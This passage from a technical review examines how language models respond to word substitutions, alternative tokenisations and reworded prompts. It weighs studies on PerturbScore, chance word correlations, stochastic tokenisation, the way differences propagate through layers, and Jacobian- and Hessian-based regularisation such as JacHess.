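Li, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *PerturbScore*, tried to put word changes and embedding changes on one scale by comparing their effects on the output. They replaced some words in a text and measured how far BERT's output shifted, then searched for the smallest ball around the original embeddings that contained a perturbation with the same effect. The search widens the ball by 0.01 at a time, takes up to 15 gradient steps at each radius in the direction that raises the loss, and stops when the two output shifts differ by less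 than 0.005.

They applied this to film reviews with up to 30 replaced words and to short news items with up to 15. Some replacements were random and others came from TextFooler. For an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, a radius of 0.2 or less was enough to match 86% to 90% of the random changes and 52% to 55% of TextFooler's.

These numbers don't establish that replacing a word is a small step in embedding space. The gradient search picks the most damaging direction available, while replacing a word moves the embeddings towards wherever the new word lies, so a short step by the search can have the same effect as a long step by a replacement. The comparison also uses only the size of the output shift, so a replacement that made BERT more confident in the right label could be matched with a perturbation that made it less confident. The search found no match for 8% to 25% of the pairs, depending on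 the dataset, model and type of replacement, and Li and colleagues discarded them.

Their most informative result may come from repeating the search on copies of BERT trained with FreeLB, a method that perturbs the embeddings during training. These copies resisted both word replacements and embedding perturbations better, but the matching radii grew. On news items attacked with TextFooler, the share of radii at or below 0.2 fell from 52% to 20%. If FreeLB had reduced the model's sensitivity to both by the same factor, the radii would have stayed about the same. Their growth suggests that the training worked better against the perturbations it used than against replaced words, although part of the growth could be because the discarded pairs differ between the two models. Li and colleagues instead conclude that this kind of training narrows the gap between the two spaces, because the radii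 became easier to predict.

They made those predictions with a second network, which estimates the radius from the text with each replacement written beside the original word. Simpler measures do badly at this. In one news item about a battery recall, five TextFooler replacements changed BERT's label from science and technology to business, while five random replacements left it unchanged at 90% confidence. Yet both versions are the same edit distance from the original and almost equally similar to it by a standard score (0.951 and 0.947).

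The network's predictions had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.83 with the measured radii, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 for the number of replaced words. A Kendall correlation of 0.70 means the network ordered about 85% of pairs correctly. But a network trained on news items and tested on film reviews reached only 0.476, slightly below the 0.489 from counting replaced words. So the relation it learned between words and radii seems largely specific to the dataset it was trained on.

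### Words that mislead by chance

Some substitutions succeed because of chance patterns in the training data, and distance has little to do with it. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues point out in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) that in a finite set of reviews, "definitely" may happen to occur more often in positive ones, while "certainly" does not. A model trained on these reviews learns to treat "definitely" as a sign of praise. An attacker can then push a review towards "positive" by replacing "certainly" with "definitely".

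They also estimate how many such words to expect. Take V words that say nothing about the label, each making up a share p of all text, and a training set of D words split equally between two labels. For each word, take the logarithm of its frequency under one label divided by its frequency under the other. By chance alone, this number is roughly normally distributed around 0, with variance

σ² = (4/D)·(1/p − 1).

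The expected number of words for which it exceeds some threshold γ is then

V·(1 − Φ(γ/σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (Kuleshov and colleagues leave out the 4, which makes their version a lower bound.)

Suppose 10,000 uninformative words each occur once per 100,000 words of text. In a training set of a million words, about 1,400 of them will look at least twice as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. With ten million words, only about three will. The problem therefore arises with rare words and small training sets.

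The best evidence that this weakness doesn't require an embedding space is that a naive Bayes classifier also has it. This classifier only counts words, so it has no embedding space to smooth. On business reviews, its accuracy was 88.0% on clean text, 86.8% after random changes and 44.5% under an attack that typically replaced about a tenth of the words. An LSTM, an older type of neural network that does use embeddings, scored 94.7%, 94.5% and 33.2% in the same three conditions.

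However, chance correlations can't fully explain the neural networks' errors. If they did, replacements that fooled one model should also have fooled the others trained on the same reviews. But when Kuleshov and colleagues gave three other models the reviews they had altered to fool the LSTM, those models still labelled 81% to 91% of them correctly.

They also tested how much of the weakness lies in the embedding space by training an LSTM on perturbed embeddings, using DNA rather than text. The model had to recognise genuine mouse coding sequences, and the attack swapped letters without changing the resulting protein. The training raised accuracy under attack from 8.9% to 33.9%, with clean accuracy almost the same (94.6% and 94.7%). This supports the view that part of the weakness lay in the embedding space. The rest can't be attributed to chance correlations of rare tokens, because DNA has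 only four letters and all of them are common. The experiment provides little evidence about how much each of these two causes contributes in language.

### When one token becomes several

In all these examples, each new word takes the position of the word it replaces. But a typo can split a word into several tokens and shift all the later ones. If "The funny film" has three tokens and "The fnuny film" has five, then with 4,096 numbers per token, x has 12,288 coordinates and x′ has 20,480. Because these lengths differ, x − x′ and the Lipschitz ratio are both undefined.

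Even a correctly spelled word can have several tokenisations. "Revolution" may be one token, but "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" spell the same word, as do ten single letters. Models normally train only on the standard tokenisation that the tokeniser produces. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), Steger, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion weights on letter puzzles, such as which of four words contains the most b's. It answered 94% correctly with the standard tokenisation. Random tokenisations of the same questions lowered its accuracy by 29.8 percentage points, and a search for the worst tokenisation lowered it to 6.1%. Ordinary users can't carry out this attack, because they can't control how the tokeniser splits what they type.

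Steger and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on varied tokenisations. An existing method, StochasTok, repeatedly splits a token into two, so it can't split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. Their method, Uniform-K, samples evenly from all tokenisations of the input that have a given number of extra splits. Uniform-K raised accuracy under the worst tokenisation found to 69.6%. In one setting, the model scored 96.2% with standard tokenisation and lost 0.6 points with random tokenisations. A further comparison suggested that the gain over StochasTok came from the greater variety of splits rather than from sampling them evenly.

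Letter puzzles are an extreme case, because the answer depends on the letters inside each token. On ordinary questions, random tokenisation reduced accuracy much less, even for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model without such fine-tuning. The model's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 71.3% on school science and from 81.4% to 79.5% on everyday physics.

The same larger model also became more robust without any change to its weights. With five solved letter puzzles in the prompt as examples, it scored 18.8% under the worst tokenisation found. When the examples had varied tokenisations, it scored about 50%. A Lipschitz constant for the network as a whole cannot explain this gain, because the network was the same in both cases.

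Steger and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the output of a one-layer transformer can move:

‖f(s₁) − f(s₂)‖ ≤ C·√2·‖W‖·√k.

Here s₁ and s₂ are two tokenisations of the same text, k is the token edit distance between them, W is the embedding table written as a matrix, and C depends on the size of the other weights. The proof represents each token as a column with a 1 in the token's row and 0s elsewhere. Replacing one token with another changes its column by a vector of length √2, so k replacements change the matrix of these columns by at most √(2k). Multiplying by W turns this into a bound on the change in the embeddings, and C limits how much the rest of the network can magnify that change. Because the bound grows with √k, four times as many replacements double it.

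The proof assumes two sequences of equal length that differ in at most k positions, but splitting a token adds a column and moves every later one. In a text of 50 tokens, splitting the second can change all 49 columns from that point on and add another, yet it counts as an edit distance of only 2, one for each new token. The proof therefore excludes most of the tokenisations in the experiments. Even where the bound holds, it doesn't imply that varied training makes the model smoother, because it doesn't imply that such training reduces the weights.

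Steger and colleagues sampled 50 tokenisations of each of 1,000 common English words. They scaled the model's representations to length 1 and compared those of the sampled tokenisations with that of the word's standard tokenisation. Fine-tuning on varied tokenisations brought the representations closer together, especially in the deeper layers, but ordinary fine-tuning did not.

In a model with 50 million weights, using varied tokenisations throughout pretraining raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 29.8 to 53.1 on text with standard tokenisation, but lowered it from 475 to 30 on heavily split text. On a benchmark of tokenisation problems, overall accuracy with standard tokenisation fell from 37.5% to 36.2%. Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 41.5% on questions with keyboard typos, but fell from 58.5% to 41.5% on questions with contractions. The typo and contraction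 percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 41, so the improvement on typos would amount to five questions.

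## How a change travels through the layers to the answer

After a new word changes the embeddings, dozens of layers process the difference before the model computes its scores. They can shrink the difference, magnify it or change its direction. Three studies from 2026 followed such differences through language models. The first attributes prompt sensitivity mainly to the size of the difference, but the other two found that size often doesn't predict what happens to the answer.

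### A bound on prompt sensitivity

The bound that Liu and Chu place on the effect of rewording a prompt, ‖∇log p‖·‖Δh‖, comes from a first-order Taylor expansion. The expansion treats the log probability of the correct answer as a straight line between the two prompts' vectors at some layer, h₀ and h₀ + Δh:

Δ log p ≈ ∇log p(h₀) · Δh = ‖∇log p‖·‖Δh‖·cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the gradient and Δh. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so dropping it gives the bound.

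Dropping the cosine can make the bound very loose. Suppose the gradient has length 0.1 and Δh has length 70. The bound then allows the log probability to change by 7, which would multiply or divide the probability by about 1,100. But in a space of 3,000 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The log probability might therefore change by only 0.14, which would change the probability by a factor of 1.15.

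Liu and Chu measured both parts of the bound in eleven models with up to four billion weights, using twelve phrasings of the instructions around each question. In their three-billion-weight Llama model, the gradient shrank with depth, but Δh grew enough to outweigh this. The bound rose through the layers in all eleven models. They conclude that language models push apart prompts with the same meaning, which keeps the bound too high to guarantee similar answers.

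However, two prompts have only one pair of output probabilities, so the bounds from all layers apply to the same difference between them. A higher bound is therefore a weaker one, and doesn't mean that the answers drift apart. The early bounds also miss differences that are still in earlier tokens, because each prompt contributes a single vector, apparently the one at its last position. Four of the twelve phrasings end in "Answer:", and for any two of these, a Llama model starts with identical vectors at that position. The bound is then zero, although the outputs differ. Attention brings the difference from the earlier tokens to the last position layer by layer, which accounts for part of the growth in ‖Δh‖.

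The correlation with PromptSensiScore is also weaker evidence than it might seem. It holds within each family of models, but each family contributed only two or three sizes, and Liu and Chu show the relation as fitted lines without a coefficient. Their ranking of everyday changes is more useful. In most models typos moved the vector furthest, followed by slips in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then paraphrases. They attribute this to typos breaking words into different tokens. (They also compared replaced words with shifted or reordered instructions, but the main text and the appendix report opposite results.)

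Their strongest evidence that Δh matters comes from an intervention. They ran a model on one prompt, replaced its vector at a chosen layer with the vector from another phrasing, and then ran the remaining layers. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probabilities for two phrasings differed by 2.49 on average without this intervention, a factor of 12 in probability. Replacing the vector a quarter of the way through the network reduced the average difference to 1.66. Replacing it halfway through reduced the difference to 1.06, and replacing it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, a factor of about 2. The other models behaved similarly.

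This shows that much of the difference passes through the overwritten vector, and more of it at deeper layers. But the intervention removes both the direction and the length of Δh, so it can't show which mattered. At the last layer, it would reduce the difference to zero in any model.

### Longer vectors or different directions

‖Δh‖ can also grow because the vectors get longer. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) gives this as the reason to expect longer vectors in later layers, and reports rapid growth in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Heimersheim and Turner observed exponential growth in several models in 2023, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in the smallest GPT-2, 1.5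 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B.

Two vectors of length R with cosine similarity c are R·√(2 − 2c) apart. At a similarity of 0.98, vectors of length 10 are 2 apart. If they grow to length 44 without changing direction, they are 8.8 apart. Someone who measured only distance would conclude that the vectors had dispersed.

In their appendices, Liu and Chu extend their measurements to all the models, but without scaling the vectors to a common length. The closest thing to a check with scaled vectors is in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026). They ran 10,000 passages through three models with seven or eight billion weights and compared the vectors at the last position. Distances between neighbouring vectors grew with depth, and the vectors' lengths grew in a similar pattern. The average cosine similarity stayed around 0.2 in Llama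 and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia. This shows that distances can grow across a whole network with little change in the average angle, but the passages were unrelated, so it doesn't establish whether the same holds for paraphrases.

Growth in vector length can't explain everything, because stretching two identical vectors leaves them identical. It also affects ‖Δh‖ more than the bound. Transformers rescale a vector before using it, so near the output, doubling a vector's length roughly halves its gradient, and the product of the gradient and ‖Δh‖ stays about the same. Some of the rise in the bound is therefore probably real, but the contrast with image classifiers remains unsupported.

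Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TokDrift*, rewrote computer programs in ways that change the tokens but not what the program does, such as adding a space after a full stop. In a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, they compared the vector at the end of each altered fragment with the corresponding vector from the original program. Their cosine similarity was almost 0 at the first layer, rose and mostly levelled off in the middle layers, and fell again at the last. For a few rewrites, it stayed low in the middle layers too. One of these, adding a space inside an empty pair of brackets, was also among the rewrites that most often changed whether the models' output was correct.

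The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since they cover different positions in the prompt. Where the text changed, the tokens differ, and the layers can bring their vectors together. The tokens at the end of the prompt may be identical in both versions, in which case their vectors start out the same and attention can only drive them apart.

### Output, likelihood and geometry can disagree

Chan and colleagues altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways and ran them through four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. For the smallest GPT-2, the table gives the edit distance between its continuations of the clean and altered text, and the loss, which was 3.9 on clean text.

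| Change | Continuation, 30% altered | Continuation, 50% altered | Loss, 30% altered | Loss, 50% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 0.93 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 0.85 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 0.67 | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 0.66 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 0.54 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 0.51 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

Replacing tokens and replacing words changed the continuation about equally, but replacing tokens raised the loss much more. For random character changes, raising the share of characters altered from 30% to 50% changed the continuation more but lowered the loss.

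The loss probably falls because it includes the model's attempts to predict the corruption itself. A random guess among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, while a random guess among 75 characters gives 4.3. As random characters replace more of a passage, more of it consists of short tokens from a small set, which are easier to guess. The lower loss therefore doesn't show that the model copes better with corruption.

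The measures of robustness disagree a third time when comparing model families. When Chan and colleagues replaced 30% of the tokens, the GPT-2 models looked more robust than the Qwen models by loss, which rose by about 0.86 less. They looked less robust by geometry, because the estimated intrinsic dimension of their representations changed more. The continuations changed almost equally in both families. Part of the gap in loss may come from Qwen's vocabulary, which is about three times as large as GPT-2's and makes a random token harder to guess.

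Schulte and Rügamer proved that layers with a finite Lipschitz constant can't increase the true intrinsic dimension, but the usual estimates rise in the early layers of the models they tested. They argue that the estimates instead reflect how widely the variance is spread across directions. A larger change in GPT-2's estimated intrinsic dimension is therefore hard to interpret as greater damage.

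The HotFlip attack had a larger effect than random tokens in the same positions on every measure. It did more harm in all six models, whether it altered 5% or 30% of the text. In the larger Qwen model at 30%, the loss was 9.8 under attack and 8.6 with random tokens. In the smallest GPT-2, where Chan and colleagues also measured geometry, the attack changed the representations more. They did not match how far the replacements moved the embeddings, however, so HotFlip may have moved them further as well as in a more damaging direction.

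Chan and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that carry the change. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which move information between token positions. They replaced one head's output on the altered text with its output on the clean text and measured how much of the loss this recovered. Replacing heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to recovered the most. After allowing for each head's layer and the size of its weights, the correlation between copying and recovery was 0.73 for replaced tokens and 0.51 for shuffled ones. A head that copies an earlier token forward would also copy a wrong one, though the correlation doesn't prove that copying is the cause.

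### Along and across the original difference

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the size of the difference between two vectors from its direction. The vectors are those at the last position of an original question and a reworded one. Their difference is δₐ at layer a and δ_b at a later layer b. The gain from layer a to layer b is ‖δ_b‖/‖δₐ‖.

The later difference always splits into a part along the earlier one and a part at right angles to it:

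δ_b = (1 + q)·δₐ + r, with r perpendicular to δₐ.

If q is −0.4, the layers have removed 40% of the original difference along its own direction. The vector r is whatever they have added across it. Writing ρ for ‖r‖/‖δₐ‖, Pythagoras' theorem gives

gain² = (1 + q)² + ρ².

The gain depends on the length of r but not on its direction. The film review with a margin of 2 can illustrate this if we assume the vectors have two coordinates. Two rewordings both start with δₐ = (1, 0). The layers turn one difference into (0.6, 0.8) and the other into (0.6, −0.8). Both have q = −0.4 and ρ = 0.8, so gain² = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and the gain is 1.

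Suppose that the margin rises by 1 for each unit of the first coordinate and falls by 4 for each unit of the second. The first rewording changes the margin by 0.6 − 3.2 = −2.6, which leaves −0.6, so the model gives the wrong label. The second changes it by 0.6 + 3.2 = 3.8, which leaves 5.8, so the right label is safer. Any measure based only on q, ρ and gain has the same value for both rewordings.

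Halving both differences would restore the first label, with a margin of 0.7, but it would lower the second margin from 5.8 to 3.9. By the margin argument, a difference shorter than about 0.48 could not flip either label, whatever its direction. Above that length, whether a label flips depends on the direction of the difference.

### Predicting which rewordings fail

Hu and colleagues tested how much size alone can predict. They took 500 multiple-choice exam questions and six published kinds of rewording, including irrelevant additions and sentences like "It was the film that was funny". For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly in their original form. They then used the original margin, the length of δₐ and the gain to predict which rewordings would make the model fail. They tested the predictor on questions and kinds of rewording that it had not been trained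 on.

Its accuracy is given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings that failed | 193 of 2,394 | 185 of 2,568 |
| AUROC from the margin alone | 0.869 | 0.787 |
| AUROC from margin, distance and gain | 0.953 | 0.910 |

Predictions were best between layers 52 and 54 of 64 in Qwen, and between layers 38 and 45 of 60 in Gemma. Hu and colleagues chose these layers using the same questions they used to score the predictions, so the scores are probably a little too high. An AI-assisted audit of 100 questions also rejected three of the six kinds of rewording entirely because they might change the task. Among the rewordings that passed, the AUROC for Qwen was still 0.953.

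Failed rewordings also tend to have higher gain than successful rewordings of the same question. In Qwen, 92 questions had both kinds. Hu and colleagues paired each failure with each success for the same question, so question difficulty can't explain why the failure had the higher gain in 78% of pairs.

The predictor did less well on a second set of questions, which test logical reading. Its AUROC for Qwen was 0.926, compared with 0.956 for the margin alone. Both numbers are imprecise because only 15 of 604 rewordings failed, but the distance and gain measurements had no visible benefit.

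A linear approximation failed more clearly. At layer 32, halfway through Qwen, Hu and colleagues predicted the loss of margin over each wrong option by multiplying the margin's gradient by the actual difference between the vectors. They divided this predicted loss by the available margin, so a ratio above 1 should mean a wrong answer. The ratio's AUROC was 0.683, compared with 0.869 for the margin alone, and the ratio almost never exceeded 1 even when the model failed. Liu and Chu's bound relies on the same kind of approximation, so its values at middle layers may be of little use for predicting which answers will change.

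The approximation works better near the output. In a later test at layer 54, Hu and colleagues moved only the vector at the last position, which changed the margin by 0.90 on average. The linear estimate of this change was off by 0.18. The effect of rewording the whole prompt differed from the effect of moving that one vector by 0.39 on average, so some of the change still travels through other positions even ten layers before the end.

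### Moving the vectors directly

To test whether shrinking the difference between the vectors for a reworded question and its original would repair the answer, Hu and colleagues changed Qwen's vectors directly. For 187 failed rewordings, they moved the last position's vector at layer 54 back towards its value for the original question. Halving the difference repaired 51% of the answers, and removing it repaired 81%. In the opposite test, they increased the difference by 50% for 187 rewordings that the model had answered correctly, and 9.6% of them then failed.

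Whether moving the vector repaired a failure depended on the direction of the move. In 72 failed cases, a step halfway back to the original vector repaired 51%. Random steps of the same length repaired 2.8%, and random steps at right angles to the direction back repaired 1.6%.

To separate direction from gain, Hu and colleagues used questions that had both a failed and a successful rewording. The failed rewordings had a larger squared gain between layers 52 and 54, by 0.44 on average, and 87% of this excess came from ρ², the part across the original difference. They then gave the failed rewording the direction of the successful one's r, but kept the failed rewording's own q, ρ and gain. This is the same situation as in the two-coordinate example, but in a real model. The change in direction repaired 33 of 44 failures (75%).

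Random directions with the same geometry repaired about 39%. A random direction in thousands of dimensions barely affects the margin, so replacing r with one probably removes most of the harm. The reverse swap is more informative because giving a successful rewording the direction of a failed one made 34% of answers wrong, compared with about 1% for random directions. The gain was the same throughout.

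In Gemma, they changed the vector at layer 38 and let the model compute layer 45. They used corrections borrowed from other questions and mirror images of those corrections, which moved the vector equally far and left it equally close to the original. For failed rewordings, when the corrections came from other kinds of rewording, the mirror images shrank the difference at layer 45 by 2.2 on average and the borrowed corrections shrank it by 0.9. The mirror images repaired 3 of 96 answers and the borrowed corrections repaired 5. The greater shrinkage brought no visible advantage, though these counts are too small to favour either method.

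### When shrinking the difference doesn't help

Hu and colleagues next looked for a single component of Qwen that they could correct to help across rewordings of the logical-reading questions. They replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward block, the two halves of each layer, with its value for the original question and let the remaining layers recompute. Over 244 rewordings, this reduced the difference in later layers by about 10%. But it did not clearly improve the margin on average, and it corrected none of the three wrong answers in the sample.

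Their follow-up suggests that correcting the attention output of layer 54 had little effect on average because it undid both harmful and helpful changes, which nearly cancelled. Among rewordings that the model had answered correctly, the correction's average score was 0.38 for those that had lowered the margin and −0.40 for those that had raised it. Positive scores mean that moving towards the original helps.

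They therefore limited the next test, on 250 new questions, to failures. The correction repaired 13 of 27 wrong answers, whereas 108 random corrections of the same size repaired none. But the correction might simply have pushed the model toward one answer letter, such as B.

To test this, they put the answer options in four orders. They also added a second control, which used corrections taken from other questions whose right answer had the same letter. For each order, the model's own correction was the difference between its outputs for the original and reworded question.

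| Correction | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|
| From the same question | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| From another question with the same answer letter | 10 of 148 (7%) |
| Random | 0 of 148 (0%) |

The borrowed corrections did better than random ones, so the answer letter explains some of the effect, but far from all of it. The 37 failures came from only 23 questions, so the percentages are rough.

Whether a rewording led the model to a wrong answer depended heavily on the order of the options. Of the 32 rewordings that failed at least once, 28 failed in only one of the four orders, and none failed in all four. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that some rewordings are inherently harmful.

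It also makes a reusable correction unlikely. When Hu and colleagues inserted the layer's clean output from the original order into a new order, Qwen chose the letter that had been correct in the original order in 25% of cases, up from 0.5%. These insertions typically moved the layer's output about five times as far as the proper corrections did, so the size of the change may have contributed.

### What this means for smoothing

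The experiments partly support smoothing. Moving a failed rewording's vector back towards the original's repaired many answers, and moving it closer repaired more. But Hu and colleagues included only questions that the model had answered correctly in their original wording, so the vector was always moved towards one that gave the right answer. That advantage disappears when the original wording misled the model.

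The code rewrites that Li and colleagues tested changed whether the output was correct in 8% to 9% of affected tasks on average. Yet no rewrite changed the average accuracy of the nine models by more than 2.9 percentage points, because many wrong outputs became right while right ones became wrong. A model unaffected by these rewrites would be more consistent, but its accuracy might hardly change.

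Smoothing a hidden layer reduces differences whether or not they affect the answer. For example, a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the layer's Jacobian weights directions equally whether they lower the margin, raise it or leave it unchanged. Training could therefore reduce the norm considerably by suppressing harmless directions while leaving the few dangerous ones almost untouched. The gradient of the margin with respect to the embeddings is more relevant because it measures only changes that affect the choice between answers. But this gradient describes only small steps, and the failed prediction at layer 32 shows how unreliable a linear estimate can be for a real rewording.

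None of the three studies trained a smoother model. Their repairs also need the vector for the original wording, which a model in use doesn't have. A smoothing method has to change the weights in advance, without knowing how a question will be reworded or which direction will be harmful for that question and order of answers.

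## Penalising the Jacobian and the Hessian

The most direct way to smooth a model is to compute how sensitive it is at each training text and add a measure of that sensitivity to the loss. Older methods, developed for images, penalise only the derivatives of the scores, whereas JacHess penalises those of every layer. JacHess clearly raised accuracy on ordinary text, but the evidence that it made the models more robust is weaker, especially for the two largest models.

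### The Jacobian of the scores

Jacobian regularisation, in the form that Hoffman and colleagues gave it in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, minimises

Loss + (λ/2)·‖J(x)‖_F²,

averaged over a batch of training examples. J is the Jacobian of the scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One backward pass computes a random projection of J (the Hutchinson estimator). A second pass differentiates the squared length of that projection with respect to the weights, which gives the change in weights that would shrink it. Computing J exactly would take one pass per label, or a thousand passes for a dataset with a thousand categories. With a single projection, training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on handwritten digits and about twice as long on small colour photographs.

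Double backpropagation, the older method, penalises the gradient of the loss rather than the scores. With two labels, a margin m and a probability p for the correct label, that gradient is

∇ₓLoss = −(1 − p)·∇ₓm.

For the film review, 1 − p is 0.12. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes ∇ₓm ten times as large but 1 − p almost zero, so the penalty nearly vanishes, although the label still flips at exactly the same points. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) justifies this penalty heuristically by arguing that small loss gradients should make gradient-based attacks harder, but that also describes gradient masking. A penalty on the scores' Jacobian does not reward overconfidence in this way. In an experiment on handwritten digits, *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) found that penalising the Jacobian of the scores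 worked somewhat better than penalising that of the probabilities, and that a random projection worked as well as the full matrix.

An ordinary L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, provides some of the smoothing with less computation because it involves no derivatives with respect to the input. On the digits where the Jacobian penalty cut the norm from 32.9 to 1.1, Hoffman and colleagues reduced it to 4.6 with an L2 penalty.

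### Adding curvature

A gradient predicts the change in a score only over a short step. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft, 2020) therefore adds second derivatives. Its method, Cross-Hölder regularisation, subtracts each rival label's score from the correct label's score and penalises the gradient and Hessian of the difference. The penalty is unaffected by changes that raise all the scores equally, which cannot affect the label.

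For two labels, they proved that any step δ that flips the label must satisfy

‖δ‖ ≥ max over R of min{ R, m / (‖∇m‖ + (R/2)·K_R) },

where K_R is the largest norm of the margin's Hessian anywhere within distance R. The film review has a margin of 2. Suppose the margin's gradient has length 4 at that point. If the margin were linear, no step shorter than 2/4 = 0.5 could flip the label. If the Hessian norm can reach 5, the slope may steepen on the way and the guaranteed distance falls to 0.4, since 2/(4 + 0.2·5) = 0.4.

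The theorem requires the largest Hessian norm in the ball, but the training algorithm uses only the norm at x. Mustafa and colleagues justify this by assuming that the margin is close to quadratic near x, because a quadratic has the same Hessian everywhere. At each update, the algorithm runs ten steps of gradient ascent to search for the direction of strongest curvature. Each step multiplies the Hessian by a vector without writing out the matrix.

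Mustafa and colleagues attacked the resulting classifiers with 50-step gradient attacks from ten random starting points. On handwritten digits, the curvature term beat the gradient penalty only for perturbations larger than 4. On pictures of clothing, it also beat the gradient penalty, but for perturbations up to 4 it did worse than adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked examples. They call their evaluation preliminary.

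### How JacHess works

Both of these methods look only at the scores. Jukić and Šnajder apply their penalty to the output of each layer k, differentiated with respect to the embeddings:

Σₖ λₖ·( ‖Jₖ‖_F + Σ_d ‖Hₖ,d‖_F ).

Jₖ is the Jacobian of layer k's representations, and Hₖ,d is the Hessian of one output number d. The norms sum over all tokens in the text. For each batch, JacHess draws a new random set of these output numbers, ten per layer by default.

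The layer weights λₖ depend on the pretrained model. Before fine-tuning, Jukić and Šnajder measure each layer's Jacobian norm jₖ and then set

λ = ξ·softmax(−j),

where ξ equals the learning rate. The layers that were smoothest to begin with get the largest weights. Three layers with norms of 1, 2 and 3 would receive 67%, 24% and 9% of the total. The aim is to preserve the pretrained model's distribution of smoothness across layers, and with it what the model has already learned. But softmax responds to absolute differences. With norms of 10, 20 and 30, the first layer would receive over 99.99% of the weight, so in a network whose norms differ widely JacHess may in effect smooth only one or two layers.

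The simpler way to apply the penalty is to add it to the loss on the labelled training texts. The dual mode instead alternates between minimising the ordinary loss on labelled texts and minimising the penalty alone on a separate set of unlabelled texts. The second phase needs no labels, but it does not train the model to give right answers. A model that gave every text the same representation would minimise the penalty, and only the labelled phase prevents this.

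### Accuracy on clean text

Jukić and Šnajder fine-tuned five models: BERT, three sizes of Meta's OPT, and Llama-2-7B. For the two largest, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They tested the models on eight tasks from the GLUE benchmark, including grammar judgements, film-review sentiment, paraphrase detection and logical inference. They capped the training sets at 10,000 examples and averaged the results over five random seeds.

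| Average GLUE score | BERT | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-6.7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | .752 | .694 | .826 | .844 | .868 |
| Jacobian, training texts | .749 | .697 | .824 | .846 | .852 |
| Jacobian, unlabelled texts | .753 | .704 | .830 | .850 | .863 |
| Cross-Hölder, unlabelled texts | .762 | .715 | .837 | .850 | .866 |
| More pretraining on task texts | .766 | .722 | .840 | .858 | .875 |
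| JacHess, training texts | .765 | .724 | .838 | .852 | .876 |
| JacHess, unlabelled texts | .783 | .739 | .846 | .870 | .895 |

In the dual mode, JacHess gained 2.0 to 4.5 points over plain fine-tuning (a point is 0.01). Penalties on the scores alone helped much less, and on Llama-2-7B they made results worse. There, the Jacobian penalty on training texts lowered the result by 1.6 points, and both older methods stayed below plain fine-tuning even with unlabelled texts. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for flat minima, reached .869 on Llama, practically the same as no regularisation.

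BERT and Llama both improved most on the grammar test, BERT from .466 to .557 and Llama from .691 to .746. This doesn't fit well with the idea that JacHess works by making a model ignore small changes of wording, because changing one word in a grammar test often changes the right answer.

The significance tests warrant some caution. With five seeds per method, the smallest possible p-value from a two-sided rank test is 2/252, or about 0.008. A correction across all eight tasks would require the smallest p-value to be at most 0.00625, so Jukić and Šnajder must have corrected across fewer comparisons to mark so many differences as significant. Regularisation also tends to help most when labelled data are scarce, and the cap of 10,000 examples left several tasks with less data than was available.

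The dual mode also uses 1,000 more texts than plain fine-tuning. The best control for this is the row for TAPT, which continues pretraining by predicting next or missing words in unlabelled texts from the task. JacHess in the dual mode beat TAPT by 0.6 to 2.0 points, so the extra text can't be the whole explanation. But TAPT normally uses far more than 1,000 texts, so it is a weak competitor here. When JacHess used only the training texts, it did about as well as TAPT, except on OPT-6.7B, where it did slightly worse.

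The two versions of JacHess use different texts, but they also differ in procedure, because one adds the penalty to the loss and the other alternates between the two. A further control that alternated on the original training texts would have separated the effect of the texts from that of the procedure.

### Noise and missing words

In the first of two robustness tests, Jukić and Šnajder added Gaussian noise of increasing size to every embedding. Accuracy fell more slowly with JacHess than with plain fine-tuning. In their 2024 preprint, they report that Cross-Hölder brought no significant improvement under this noise, and suggest that JacHess did better because it also regularises the intermediate layers. However, adding random noise tests only average sensitivity.

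In the second test, Jukić and Šnajder replaced 5% to 20% of the tokens with the "unknown" marker. Comparing these results with the clean scores shows whether a model is more robust or only started from a higher score, provided both use the same measure. The clean average mixes accuracy with F1 for paraphrases, a rank correlation for sentence similarity and another correlation for grammar. The corrupted results are labelled "average predictive accuracy", but accuracy makes no sense for sentence similarity, which is a number from 0 to 5. The preprint uses the same label for the mixed average, so the two measures are very probably the same and the scores can be subtracted.

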